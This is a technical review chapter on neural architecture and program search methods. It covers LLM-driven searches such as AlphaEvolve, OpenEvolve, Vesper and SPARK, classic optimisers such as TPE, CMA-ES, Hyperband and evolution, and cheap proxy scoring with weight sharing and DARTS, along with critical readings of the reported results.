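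Those figures come from one run per task. When the whole process was repeated ten times on six tasks, the slot search brought a statistically significant gain on three. On the other three, the average test error rose slightly. On Spherical, which uses images projected onto a sphere, the average error fell from 47.4% to 45.2%, much less than the drop from 45.1% to 38.7% in the main run.

The slots were tested without the model's seed by building them around a standard hand-designed network. On Spherical, searching those slots cut the error from 71.7% to 53.5%, but the model's seed had reached 45.1% with the same number of candidates. The seed therefore accounts for most of the result. Slot search is more useful once the model has stopped improving. On several tasks, switching to it at that point gave a better network than prompting the model for more designs.

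The outcome also depends on what the model puts in the slots. On Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem, three language models proposed seeds of the same type, but the slot search improved only the one from Claude Opus. Sonnet's alternatives for the most important layers all kept the same central operation, so the search had no meaningful choice. Opus had included a different operation, and the search selected it. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6, wrote some defective modules, and the slot search made its seeds worse on five of six tasks.

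### Do agents search architectures or tune settings?

An agent with a wide search space may use only a small part of it, as the autoresearch agent did when it mostly tuned settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, March 2026) studied whether agents do this, using 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days to improve the recognition of collisions in dashcam videos.

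The agents filled in a configuration for each candidate instead of writing free-form code. Each configuration specified one of six backbones (large pretrained networks that turn video frames into features and do not change during training), one of five encoders (smaller networks trained on those features), and one of four ways to pool the results. With the loss and training options, there are $6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 \times 5 = 108{,}000$ combinations, before counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

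Li grouped the runs by backbone and encoder and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of run $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, and $n_g$ and $\bar{y}_g$ are the size and average of group $g$. The result was 0.94. Li interprets this as architecture explaining 94% of the variance in scores and hyperparameters 6%, and takes it as evidence that the agents really do search architectures.

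The 94% comes from only 838 runs in 12 groups. When Li sampled ten runs from each of 11 groups to keep large groups from dominating, the share fell to 50%. Most of the effect also comes from the choice of backbone. Among runs with V-JEPA 2, the winning backbone, the choice of encoder explained 3.5% of the variation. Picking the best of several pretrained networks is valuable, but it is very different from designing an architecture.

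A more basic problem is that the statistic measures how much a choice affects the score, not how the agents spend their time. Suppose an agent tries a poor backbone ten times and then spends 1,000 runs tuning a good one. If the backbones' scores differ by 0.3 and tuning changes the score by about 0.01, $\eta^2$ is still about 0.9, although 99% of the runs were tuning. Li's check on a second collision dataset, where architecture explained 75% of the variance, does not resolve this because its 31 configurations were random rather than chosen by an agent.

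The record of what the agents tried is better evidence. They spent ten days on backbones made for still images before one of them proposed V-JEPA 2, which is made for video. They later combined three backbones, an option outside the original search space. This is more than tuning, although their instructions also required diverse proposals.

Software bugs affected about 8,975 of the experiments. For much of the campaign, the code ignored the chosen loss function and always used the same pooling, so the agents were comparing options that made no difference. The scores are also hard to interpret. Li gives the best average precision (how well the model ranks collisions above other clips) as 0.9245 in one place, but as 0.9852 after 50 runs in a comparison with random search, which reached 0.9648. That comparison starts counting after the last bug fix, when the agents had already learned from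 thousands of earlier runs to use V-JEPA 2 as the backbone.

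## Choosing a search method

After fixing the metric and the search space, researchers have to choose a rule for picking the next candidate. The simplest rule doesn't use earlier scores. Other rules use them in different ways, and each suits a certain kind of space and budget.

### Random search

In a random search, a person gives every setting a range and a probability distribution. The computer draws each candidate's values from these distributions.

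The sampling distribution affects which values a search tries most often. In the space that Ferreira and colleagues defined for autoresearch, one learning rate can range from 0.01 to 2.0. Sampling uniformly on an ordinary scale would put fewer than 5% of the trials below 0.1, while the logarithmic scale they used puts about 43% there.

The chance that at least one of $n$ draws lands in the best fraction $q$ of the space is:

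$$1 - (1 - q)^{n}$$

Random search with 60 draws has about a 95% chance of finding a candidate in the best 5%. The same chance of finding one in the best 1% takes about 300 draws, and the best 0.1% takes about 3,000. These numbers don't depend on the size of the space, so random search can handle spaces far too large for a grid. A grid with three values for each of the 14 settings in the autoresearch space would contain $3^{14} \approx 4.8$ million candidates, or 45 years of five-minute runs. A grid also wastes runs when only a few settings matter, as James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2012. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tries just three values of it in nine runs, while random search tries nine.

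However, the formula doesn't say how good the best 5% is. In a wide space where most candidates fail, it may be poor.

Random search needs only a sampler and an evaluator, and its runs are independent, so any number of machines can work at once. It suits a narrow space where most candidates are decent, and it is a good first step on an unfamiliar problem.

### Evolution with ageing

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scored candidates and creates new ones by making small changes, called mutations, to existing ones. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced a version with ageing in 2018. At each step, the search samples a few candidates at random, copies the best of them with one mutation, trains and scores the copy, adds it to the population, and discards the oldest member.

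This example uses a population of six cells from the NAS-Bench-201 space, with invented scores. Each cell has six connections with one operation on each, and the search samples three cells per step.

| Cell | Steps since it entered | Validation accuracy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 91.4% | no |
| B | 5 | 89.8% | yes |
| C | 4 | 90.6% | no |
| D | 3 | 90.9% | yes |
| E | 2 | 88.7% | yes |
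| F | 1 | 90.2% | no |

Cell D has the best score in the sample and becomes the parent. The search picks one of D's connections at random and replaces the averaging operation there with a 3-by-3 convolution. The new cell, G, reaches 91.1% after training and joins the population. The search then discards A because it is the oldest, even though it has the highest score. A remains in the record, so the search can still return it at the end.

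Discarding the best cell protects the search against lucky scores. If A's 91.4% came from a lucky training run, a search without ageing could keep choosing A as a parent. With ageing, a design lasts only if its descendants also score well in their own training runs.

The sample size controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Real and colleagues used a population of 100 and samples of 25, so the parent was on average about the fourth best of the 100. With samples of two, it would have been about the 34th best.

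Evolution works on anything a program can mutate, including cells, grammars and code, and it runs well in parallel on many machines. But its mutations are random and most make the candidate worse, so it usually needs hundreds or thousands of evaluations.

### Bayesian optimisation and the tree-structured Parzen estimator

If every evaluation takes a lot of computation, choosing the next candidate carefully is worth some extra computation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses the model to find a promising candidate, scores that candidate and fits the model again. In the classic version, the model is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for each untested candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

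The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues published in 2011, models the settings instead of the scores. It works in five steps:

1. Score a few random candidates.
2. Split the trials into a good group, containing the best fraction $\gamma$, and a bad group with the rest.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the range of a setting, by placing a small bell curve on every trial and averaging the curves. Call the good group's density $\ell(x)$ and the bad group's density $g(x)$.
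4. Draw some values from $\ell(x)$ and choose the one with the highest ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$.
5. Score it, add it to the record and return to step 2.

The ratio follows from a standard criterion, expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate will beat the threshold between the groups, counting failures as zero. Under TPE's assumptions:

$$\text{EI}(x) \propto \left(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g(x)}{\ell(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

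This is largest where $\ell(x)/g(x)$ is largest.

Suppose six runs with learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 gave losses of 1.010, 0.998, 0.988, 0.991, 0.996 and 1.012. With $\gamma = 1/3$, the good group contains 0.02 and 0.04. Each bell curve has a standard deviation of one doubling of the learning rate. If TPE draws 0.013, 0.028 and 0.070 from the good density, their ratios of good to bad density are 1.6, 4.8 and 1.2. The next run therefore uses 0.028, which lies between the two best trials and away from the four bad ones.

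The "tree-structured" part of TPE handles settings that exist only in some candidates, such as the filter size of a ninth layer. TPE estimates the density for that setting only from trials that had a ninth layer. It also uses information from failed runs. Ferreira and colleagues penalised runs that exceeded the memory limit, which put those runs in the bad group and steered later proposals away from similar values. Only 11% of TPE's runs exceeded the limit, compared with 56% under random search.

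The original form of TPE estimates each setting's density separately, so it can miss interactions between settings. For example, a deep network and a large batch may each fit in memory alone but exceed the limit together.

Bayesian optimisation suits a fixed list of settings and a budget of tens to a few hundred evaluations. It gains less from many parallel machines, because each proposal is better when it uses all the earlier results.

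### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) does take combinations of settings into account. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud in the space of settings, and after each batch it moves and reshapes the cloud:

$$x_i = m + \sigma\, y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The mean $m$ is the centre of the cloud and is a complete list of settings. The step size $\sigma$ controls how far the candidates spread. The covariance matrix $C$ gives the cloud's shape, including which settings tend to rise or fall together.

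In this simplified round, CMA-ES tunes two settings, learning rate and batch size, both measured in doublings from their starting values. The mean is (0, 0), the step size is 1, and the settings are uncorrelated. CMA-ES draws four candidates, and the best two are (1.0, 0.8) and (0.6, 1.0).

The new mean is the average of the best candidates, (0.8, 0.9). To update $C$, CMA-ES mixes the old matrix with one calculated from the successful steps. The product of the two coordinates averages 0.7 across these steps. If the new matrix has a weight of 20%, the covariance between learning rate and batch size rises from 0 to 0.14, and the next draws will tend to raise or lower both together. CMA-ES enlarges the step size when the mean moves in similar directions over several rounds and shrinks it when the moves cancel out. The full algorithm also gives the best candidates more weight and uses the path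 of the mean to update $C$.

CMA-ES suits numerical settings that affect one another and a budget of at least a few hundred evaluations. The autoresearch space has 13 numerical settings, so the covariance matrix $C$ contains 91 separate numbers. CMA-ES averaged 336 trials per 24-hour run, which amounts to only about 30 rounds at the 11 candidates per round given by the usual batch-size rule. CMA-ES also needs a separate rule for unordered options, such as the type of attention.

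Ferreira and colleagues combined CMA-ES with a language model, in a method called Centaur, because the state of CMA-ES is easy to read. In 30% of the trials, the language model receives the mean, step size, covariance and recent results, and may replace the settings CMA-ES proposed. In one trial, CMA-ES had suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed these to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and also chose an attention pattern that needs less memory. CMA-ES then updated its sampling distribution with the result, as it does after every trial.

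### Zoph and Le's controller

The reinforcement-learning controller that Zoph and Le built in 2016 is now mostly of historical interest. It was a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and feeds each choice into the next. For each layer of the new network, it chose the height and width of the filters, their number and their spacing. The reward $R$, which was the new network's validation accuracy, then changed the controller's weights $\theta$:

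$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the controller generates architecture $a$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If that average is 0.90 and a new network's reward is 0.93, the update makes every choice in that network slightly more likely, including the bad ones. Separating the good choices from the bad requires averaging over thousands of networks, which is a large part of why the search trained 12,800.

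Google's researchers later reported that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 61 GPU-years. Their follow-up, which produced NASNet, designed a single cell instead of a whole network and took 500 GPUs four days. Weight sharing and differentiable search then reduced the compute needed much further. In Dong and Yang's benchmark, the simpler evolutionary method also did slightly better than reinforcement learning, so there is little reason to build a reinforcement learning controller today.

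### Program search: following a candidate through AlphaEvolve

Program search can use the same evolutionary loop, with a language model replacing random mutation. FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, worked this way in 2023. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, edits files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples.

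The user supplies a complete program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The blocks can be crude at first, such as a function that returns a constant. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier.

AlphaEvolve first draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration. In one example, the parent is a classifier with three residual blocks and an accuracy of 86.2%. The prompt contains the parent's code and scores, an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, and a request for a new idea. Users can also add equations or research papers to the prompt. To vary the prompts, AlphaEvolve can choose randomly between alternative wordings and have a language model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate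 database.

The language model outputs an edit specifying a piece of the existing code and the text to replace it. In the illustration, the edit increases the number of blocks from three to six and switches to an optimiser with weight decay, a form of regularisation. AlphaEvolve uses two models to write these edits. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash proposes many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro proposes fewer but deeper ones.

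AlphaEvolve applies the edit and scores the new program. It runs a small test first to catch faulty code, then moves the program on to harder tests only if it does well enough on the easier ones. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Scoring one candidate can take about 100 hours of computing if many machines share the work.

The program then enters the database with its scores and can become a parent. If only the highest scorers became parents, the population would soon consist of near-copies. AlphaEvolve's database therefore uses ideas from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their features and keeps the best in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features. A short program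 then competes only with other short programs, and can stay in the database with a lower score than a long one. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members.

OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, shows how this can work. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses it with five islands. Each parent comes from the top 20% of an island's programs with 70% probability, and from the rest otherwise. After every 50 new programs, each island copies its top 10% to neighbouring islands.

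Small edits can add up to a very different program. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, 15 mutations changed one program's optimiser, starting weights, loss function and hyperparameters. The program was a search algorithm that looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. In other problems, the user can evolve the answer itself or a function that constructs it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that construction functions work best when the answer is highly symmetric, because the code can then be short.

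AlphaEvolve suits problems where a computer can score every candidate and the best design cannot be described as a list of settings. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for code that already gives correct results but needs to perform better, and especially for NP-hard problems, for which no known method always finds the best answer quickly.

### Fixed schemes and free-running agents

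In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program chooses the parents, and the language model answers one prompt at a time without running its own code. A free-running agent, as in autoresearch, can run its code, read the training log, work out why the loss jumped and fix the code before submitting a candidate. It also decides what to investigate next.

The argument for agents is that many candidates fail for simple reasons. A single wrong array size makes a candidate unusable, and a fixed scheme then wastes the whole attempt, whereas an agent can find and correct the error within minutes.

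A fixed scheme can keep a varied population of programs, including slightly worse ones, long enough for later edits to improve them. The autoresearch agent keeps only one current version and undoes any edit that worsens the metric, so it will miss two changes that help only in combination unless it makes both at once. A fixed scheme also makes it easy to run thousands of attempts in parallel and to compare runs, because the selection rule is always the same.

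Ishibashi and colleagues compared OpenEvolve with Vesper, their own system, in which coding agents write the candidates. The task was to place 26 circles in a square without overlap and maximise the sum of their radii. Both systems used GPT-5.2-Codex and had 40 million tokens. OpenEvolve produced 1,510 candidates and reached a sum of 2.541. Vesper, run without its memory of past trials and its check for cheating, produced 452 candidates but reached 2.636, about the same as AlphaEvolve's published result.

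This result supports giving the model more work per candidate, but it is the best of two runs on one problem. The token budget also leaves out the computing time that agents use to test their code. Checking a set of circles takes very little time, but an agent that trains a network to test each idea could use a lot of GPU time before submitting a candidate. Vesper's tokens cost more, at $391 compared with $245. At equal cost, OpenEvolve reached only 2.502, but it used the ordinary GPT-5.2, which had already done worse than the Codex version at 40 million tokens.

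Vesper combines the two approaches by using agents to write candidates while keeping the islands, with the same settings as OpenEvolve. A single prompt per candidate makes sense when evaluation takes little compute and the edits are short. An agent is more useful when the code is long and a failed candidate wastes hours of training.

### Loss of diversity

Language models can settle on one region of a search space very early. Ferreira and colleagues measured this with an agent that could only choose values for the 14 settings. With every numerical range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between consecutive proposals averaged 0.057 for the agent, 0.41 for TPE and 1.38 for random search. After about 290 trials, the agent had lowered the loss only from about 0.991 to 0.990.

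A similar pattern appears in code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems, including OpenEvolve, on mathematical problems and programming contests. A language model labelled every edit, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against human ones. Tuning numerical constants was the most common kind of edit. Changes to the program's architecture were less common, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times higher.

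Much of that tuning also doesn't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to adjust only the constants in intermediate programs from the mathematical runs, with 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the final score of the whole run. It therefore makes sense to have the language model change the structure and to leave the constants to a method such as TPE.

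Besides using islands and varied prompts, a search can keep proposals diverse by limiting the information given to the proposing model. *CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025) divides the work between two language models that search a fixed architecture space. One receives all past results and writes a strategy. The other receives only the current strategy and proposes candidates, so it cannot copy earlier ones. In a space of image networks, this method tried at most 250 candidates, compared with 1,000 for the evolutionary search it replaced, and found networks that were 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate.

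Some of that success may come from the model's prior knowledge from training. In a preliminary test, the model ranked ten NAS-Bench-201 cells almost correctly without being given their scores. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands architectures, but the benchmark's results have been public since 2020 and may have been in its training data.

### Poor tracking of past trials

A language model can have the full history in its prompt and still repeat mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict scores inside a Bayesian optimiser. The two versions exceeded the memory limit in 48% and 61% of runs, about as often as random search. The 61% is weak evidence of repeated mistakes, because that version hides failed runs from the model. The other version shows them, but the model still made little use of them.

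When agents edited the code directly, fewer runs ran out of memory with larger language models. The rate was 19% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, 12% with one of 27 billion, and 5% with Claude Opus 4.6. But the 27-billion-parameter model did badly when it controlled most of the search in Centaur. The average loss was 0.990 when it controlled 80% of the trials, hardly better than the starting program, compared with 0.976 when it controlled 30%.

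In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, about 30% of the lines of code added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted, and their share of added lines grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. Some lines return for a good reason, such as undoing a failed change, but the growth suggests that the models were increasingly returning to code they had already tried.

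Access to better records may not be enough to improve a search. Ishibashi and colleagues let Vesper's agents query a database of all earlier attempts. With the check for cheating switched on, the best score fell from 2.636 to 2.631 with the larger model and from 2.627 to 2.612 with the smaller one. They suggest that reading the database left fewer tokens for new candidates. This fits the smaller model, but the larger one produced more candidates with the database (568) than without it (338).

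### Edits that change several things at once

The example edit in the AlphaEvolve paper doubled the number of blocks and changed the optimiser. If the score rises after such an edit, it's unclear which change helped, and if it falls, the search may discard a good change along with a bad one. Such edits are common. Pelleriti and colleagues found that 67.4% of edits belonged to two or more of their nine categories.

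Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search*, propose a remedy called SPARK. They divide the network's code into two regions. The "operator" region defines the network's components, and the "action" region determines how the network uses them. Each edit then takes three steps:

1. A language model chooses which region to change.
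2. It writes an instruction for the change, based on whether recent candidates have improved and why recent proposals have failed.
3. It edits the chosen region.

Software then checks that the rest of the code is unchanged and that data can flow through the network. Only candidates that pass both checks are trained.

Smaller edits should fail less often. If changing one region leaves the program working with probability $p$, changing $k$ regions leaves it working with probability of about $p^{k}$. Between 50% and 60% of SPARK's proposals were usable, compared with 25% to 30% of OpenEvolve's. These rates roughly fit the formula with $k = 2$, since $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$.

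Liu and colleagues tested SPARK on CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate classical algorithms. The search used a single task, depth-first search, which is a way of exploring a network of connected points. In one experiment, they removed parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy on depth-first search |
|---|---|
| Starting network | 46.8% |
| Free rewriting of the code | 39.4% |
| One region, chosen at random | 50.3% |
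| One region, chosen at random, with an instruction | 57.8% |
| One region, chosen by the model, without an instruction | 65.9% |
| Full SPARK | 80.5% |

Restricting each edit to one region accounts for only part of the gain. Accuracy was 11 points higher with a randomly chosen region than with free rewriting, and most of the remaining 30 points came from choosing the region well and writing an instruction. Free rewriting ended below its starting point, which is strange because a search that keeps its best program should not get worse. OpenEvolve also finished below its starting point in the main comparison, at 32.5%. Either the scores vary a lot between training runs or these searches did not count the starting network as a candidate.

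The paper's headline claim that SPARK needs 28.1 times fewer evaluations than EvoPrompting, a 2023 method, is unreliable. The figure is 1,600 divided by 57, the number of attempts SPARK needed in its best run. Liu and colleagues count all 57 attempts as evaluations, although only about half of SPARK's proposals were usable. SPARK also used a much newer language model than EvoPrompting and makes several model calls per attempt.

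The search chose its winner by accuracy on depth-first search, so that accuracy is not a held-out result either. The other CLRS tasks are a fairer test, since Liu and colleagues trained the winning design on them without searching again. Average accuracy across all 30 tasks rose from 76.0% to 83.9%, and 21 tasks improved. But accuracy on breadth-first search, which is closely related to depth-first search, fell from 99.7% to 70.6%.

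## Scoring candidates cheaply

Training every candidate fully takes a lot of compute, because a search may need thousands of scores. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evolutionary search with ageing that Real and colleagues ran in 2018 took about 3,150 GPU days on CIFAR-10. Even a space of only 32 recurrent networks took about 5,000 GPU hours when Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) trained each network ten times for *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*.

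Most searches rank candidates by a proxy score instead of by final accuracy. The proxy only needs to put the candidates in the right order, so one that scored every candidate 20 points too low would do no harm.

### Rank correlation

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of candidates and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

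Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ is the number of reversed pairs. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here is an invented example with four candidates:

| Candidate | Accuracy after full training | Accuracy after short training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 71% |
| B | 93.6% | 74% |
| C | 93.1% | 68% |
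| D | 92.5% | 65% |

Of the six pairs, only A and B are reversed, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A search using the short runs would still return B, although A is better. If C and D were reversed instead, $\tau$ would be the same, but the search would return A. Tau doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every pair the same weight, even though a search depends mostly on the order at the top.

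The share of pairs in the right order is $(1 + \tau)/2$. A tau of 0.67 means 83% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from chance. Many papers instead report Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. For the table above, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 and tau is 0.67, so a Spearman figure in one paper can't be compared directly with a tau in another.

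Noise in full training also limits how high tau can go. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks from the DARTS space with two different random seeds, and the tau between the two rankings was only 0.48. If the noise is roughly normal, even a proxy that gave each network's exact average accuracy across seeds would reach a tau of about 0.62 against the ranking from a single seed.

### Short training and successive halving

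The simplest proxy is the score after a short training run. On NAS-Bench-201, *RANK-NOSH* (2021) found that the Spearman correlation with the fully trained ranking reached 0.6 after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose steadily. Gu and colleagues train each network for one epoch, so a search of 2,000 iterations takes about 18 hours on a single consumer GPU. With one of their language models, one-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.2% to 69.2%. ResNet reaches about 94% after full training, so a one-epoch score mostly shows how fast a network learns at the start.

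Successive halving spends little on bad candidates and more on promising ones. It trains all candidates briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. Despite the name, the usual choice is to keep a third in each round. With 81 candidates, the rounds are:

| Round | Candidates | Epochs each | Total, training from scratch | Total, resuming earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
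| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| All | | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 candidates for 81 epochs would take 6,561 epochs, about 16 times the 405 needed when each round starts from scratch. Resuming from saved weights reduces the total further, but it is awkward if the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each run.

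A candidate that would finish first after full training is eliminated in the first round if it learns slowly and ranks 28th after one epoch. According to *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), an early comparison of two candidates is safe when each one's current loss differs from its final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If the candidates would end at 0.30 and 0.34, each must be less than 0.02 from its final loss. Nobody knows the final losses in advance, so it's hard to decide whether to use a compute budget for many short runs or a few long ones.

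Hyperband deals with this by running several schedules, from very aggressive elimination to none at all. The example in the paper has five:

| Candidates at the start | Epochs in the first round | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 405 |

The last row is plain random search with full training. The paper's general formula would start the three middle schedules with 34, 15 and 8 candidates, which makes their budgets more equal. When Li, Jamieson and colleagues tuned a small network for handwritten digits, the schedule starting with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband as a whole came close. But on CIFAR-10 and a set of rotated digits, repeating the most aggressive schedule beat everything else, including Hyperband.

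*DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, because one of its schedules is random search. The paper also notes that Hyperband's main weakness is that it draws candidates at random and learns nothing from earlier scores. To address this, DEHB draws candidates with an evolutionary method, and BOHB with Bayesian optimisation. Hyperband is still in use, for example in *HyperMC* (2026), which builds on it to tune a family of statistical sampling algorithms.

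### Shared weights

Weight sharing trains one large network, called a supernet, instead of training each candidate separately. In a supernet for NAS-Bench-201, each of the cell's six connections holds all five operations, so a cell needs 30 operations to represent 15,625 candidates. A common way to train the supernet is to pick a random candidate for each batch of data and update only the weights that candidate uses. To score a candidate, the search switches off the operations it doesn't use and measures its accuracy on the validation data.

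ENAS, which introduced weight sharing in 2018, cut a search from thousands of GPU days to about one. But the shared weights are a compromise, because each 3-by-3 convolution in the supernet belongs to 3,125 candidates, and weights that suit one candidate may not suit another.

Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing supernet rankings with the results of separate training. For their 32 recurrent networks, tau averaged −0.004 over ten supernets and ranged from −0.116 to 0.282, so the shared weights were essentially useless for telling which network was better. For image cells from NAS-Bench-101, an earlier tabular benchmark, tau fell from 0.441 in a space with three nodes to 0.195 in one with seven, where more candidates share each weight.

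They also ran ENAS with the benchmark's true accuracies in place of the shared-weight scores. Its chance of beating a random choice with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%. This shows that the search method worked and that the shared-weight scores caused the poor results. Using true accuracies isn't practical on a new task, because obtaining them would require the training that weight sharing is meant to avoid.

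The rankings are also unstable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) trained a supernet for 150 epochs, ranked 10,000 candidates, continued training for a tenth of an epoch and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.547, so nearly a quarter of all pairs had switched order.

Part of the problem comes from batch normalisation and is simple to fix. Many image networks use batch normalisation to rescale signals with averages recorded during training, but in a supernet these averages mix the signals of many candidates. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) recalculated them for each candidate before scoring it, and the mean rank correlation roughly tripled. The paper suggests that studies reporting poor correlations may have skipped this step.

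Some evidence also favours shared weights. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that random search did better with shared-weight scores than with early stopping, including on the text data that Yu and colleagues used. Their search space was much larger than 32 networks and may have contained more bad candidates, which are easier to spot. Shared weights are therefore more useful for discarding poor candidates than for choosing the final one.

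### DARTS

DARTS, introduced in 2018, uses a supernet but has no separate step for proposing candidates. It turns the choice between operations into a set of adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights. The output of each connection is a weighted mixture of all its possible operations:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

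The $\alpha$ values are the architecture parameters. If a convolution has $\alpha = 1$, a skip connection (which passes the signal on unchanged) has 0.6 and pooling has 0, their shares of the mixture are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The search alternates between two updates:

1. Adjust the network weights $w$ to reduce the loss on the training data.
2. Adjust the architecture parameters $\alpha$ to reduce the loss on the validation data.

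Strictly, the network should be retrained to completion after every change to $\alpha$. DARTS replaces this with a single training step of size $\xi$, so the second update follows the gradient:

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\; \alpha\big)$$

A version with less computation sets $\xi = 0$ and ignores how the weights would respond to a change in the architecture.

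When the search ends, DARTS rounds the mixture to an ordinary network by keeping each node's strongest incoming operations and dropping the rest. This network is then trained from scratch. Peng and colleagues list the search time as 4 GPU days, compared with 3,150 for the evolutionary search. But the search never scores the rounded network. In the example above, it measured the convolution at half strength, alongside a skip connection and pooling that rounding removes.

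### Why DARTS collapses, and the repairs

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four simplified search spaces. In three of them, DARTS chose skip connections for almost every position in the cell. In the fourth, it could choose between a convolution and an operation that replaces the signal with random noise, and it chose noise for five of the eight operations. In Dong and Yang's benchmark, the same tendency to favour skip connections had led DARTS to a cell made only of them.

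This happens even when DARTS succeeds in reducing the validation loss. In a space of 81 possible architectures, all of which Zela and colleagues had trained, DARTS got close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs. This shift could not be detected from the mixed network's validation error.

They trace the problem to how steeply the validation loss rises around the final $\alpha$. The steeper the rise, the more rounding $\alpha$ can increase the loss. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to $\alpha$ measures this steepness. Across 24 architectures in one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with test error.

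This suggests two fixes. One is to monitor the eigenvalue, stop the search when it rises quickly and go back to the architecture from five epochs earlier. This improved the results in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. The other is to regularise the network weights more strongly during the search. RobustDARTS runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation and keeps the best result. In the space with the noise operation, it reduced the CIFAR-10 test error from 7.20% to 3.56%.

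On the original DARTS space, the repair made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the method had been developed (2.95% error, against 2.91% without it). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reduced the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. But random search with shared weights still beat this version of RobustDARTS in four of the 12 combinations.

Other fixes change the search itself. According to *DDS-NAS* (2025), P-DARTS limits the number of skip connections and gradually removes operations, which frees resources for a deeper network closer to the final one. Peng and colleagues list a best error of 2.50% after 0.3 GPU days for P-DARTS and an average error of 3.00% after 4 GPU days for DARTS, so the two errors are not directly comparable.

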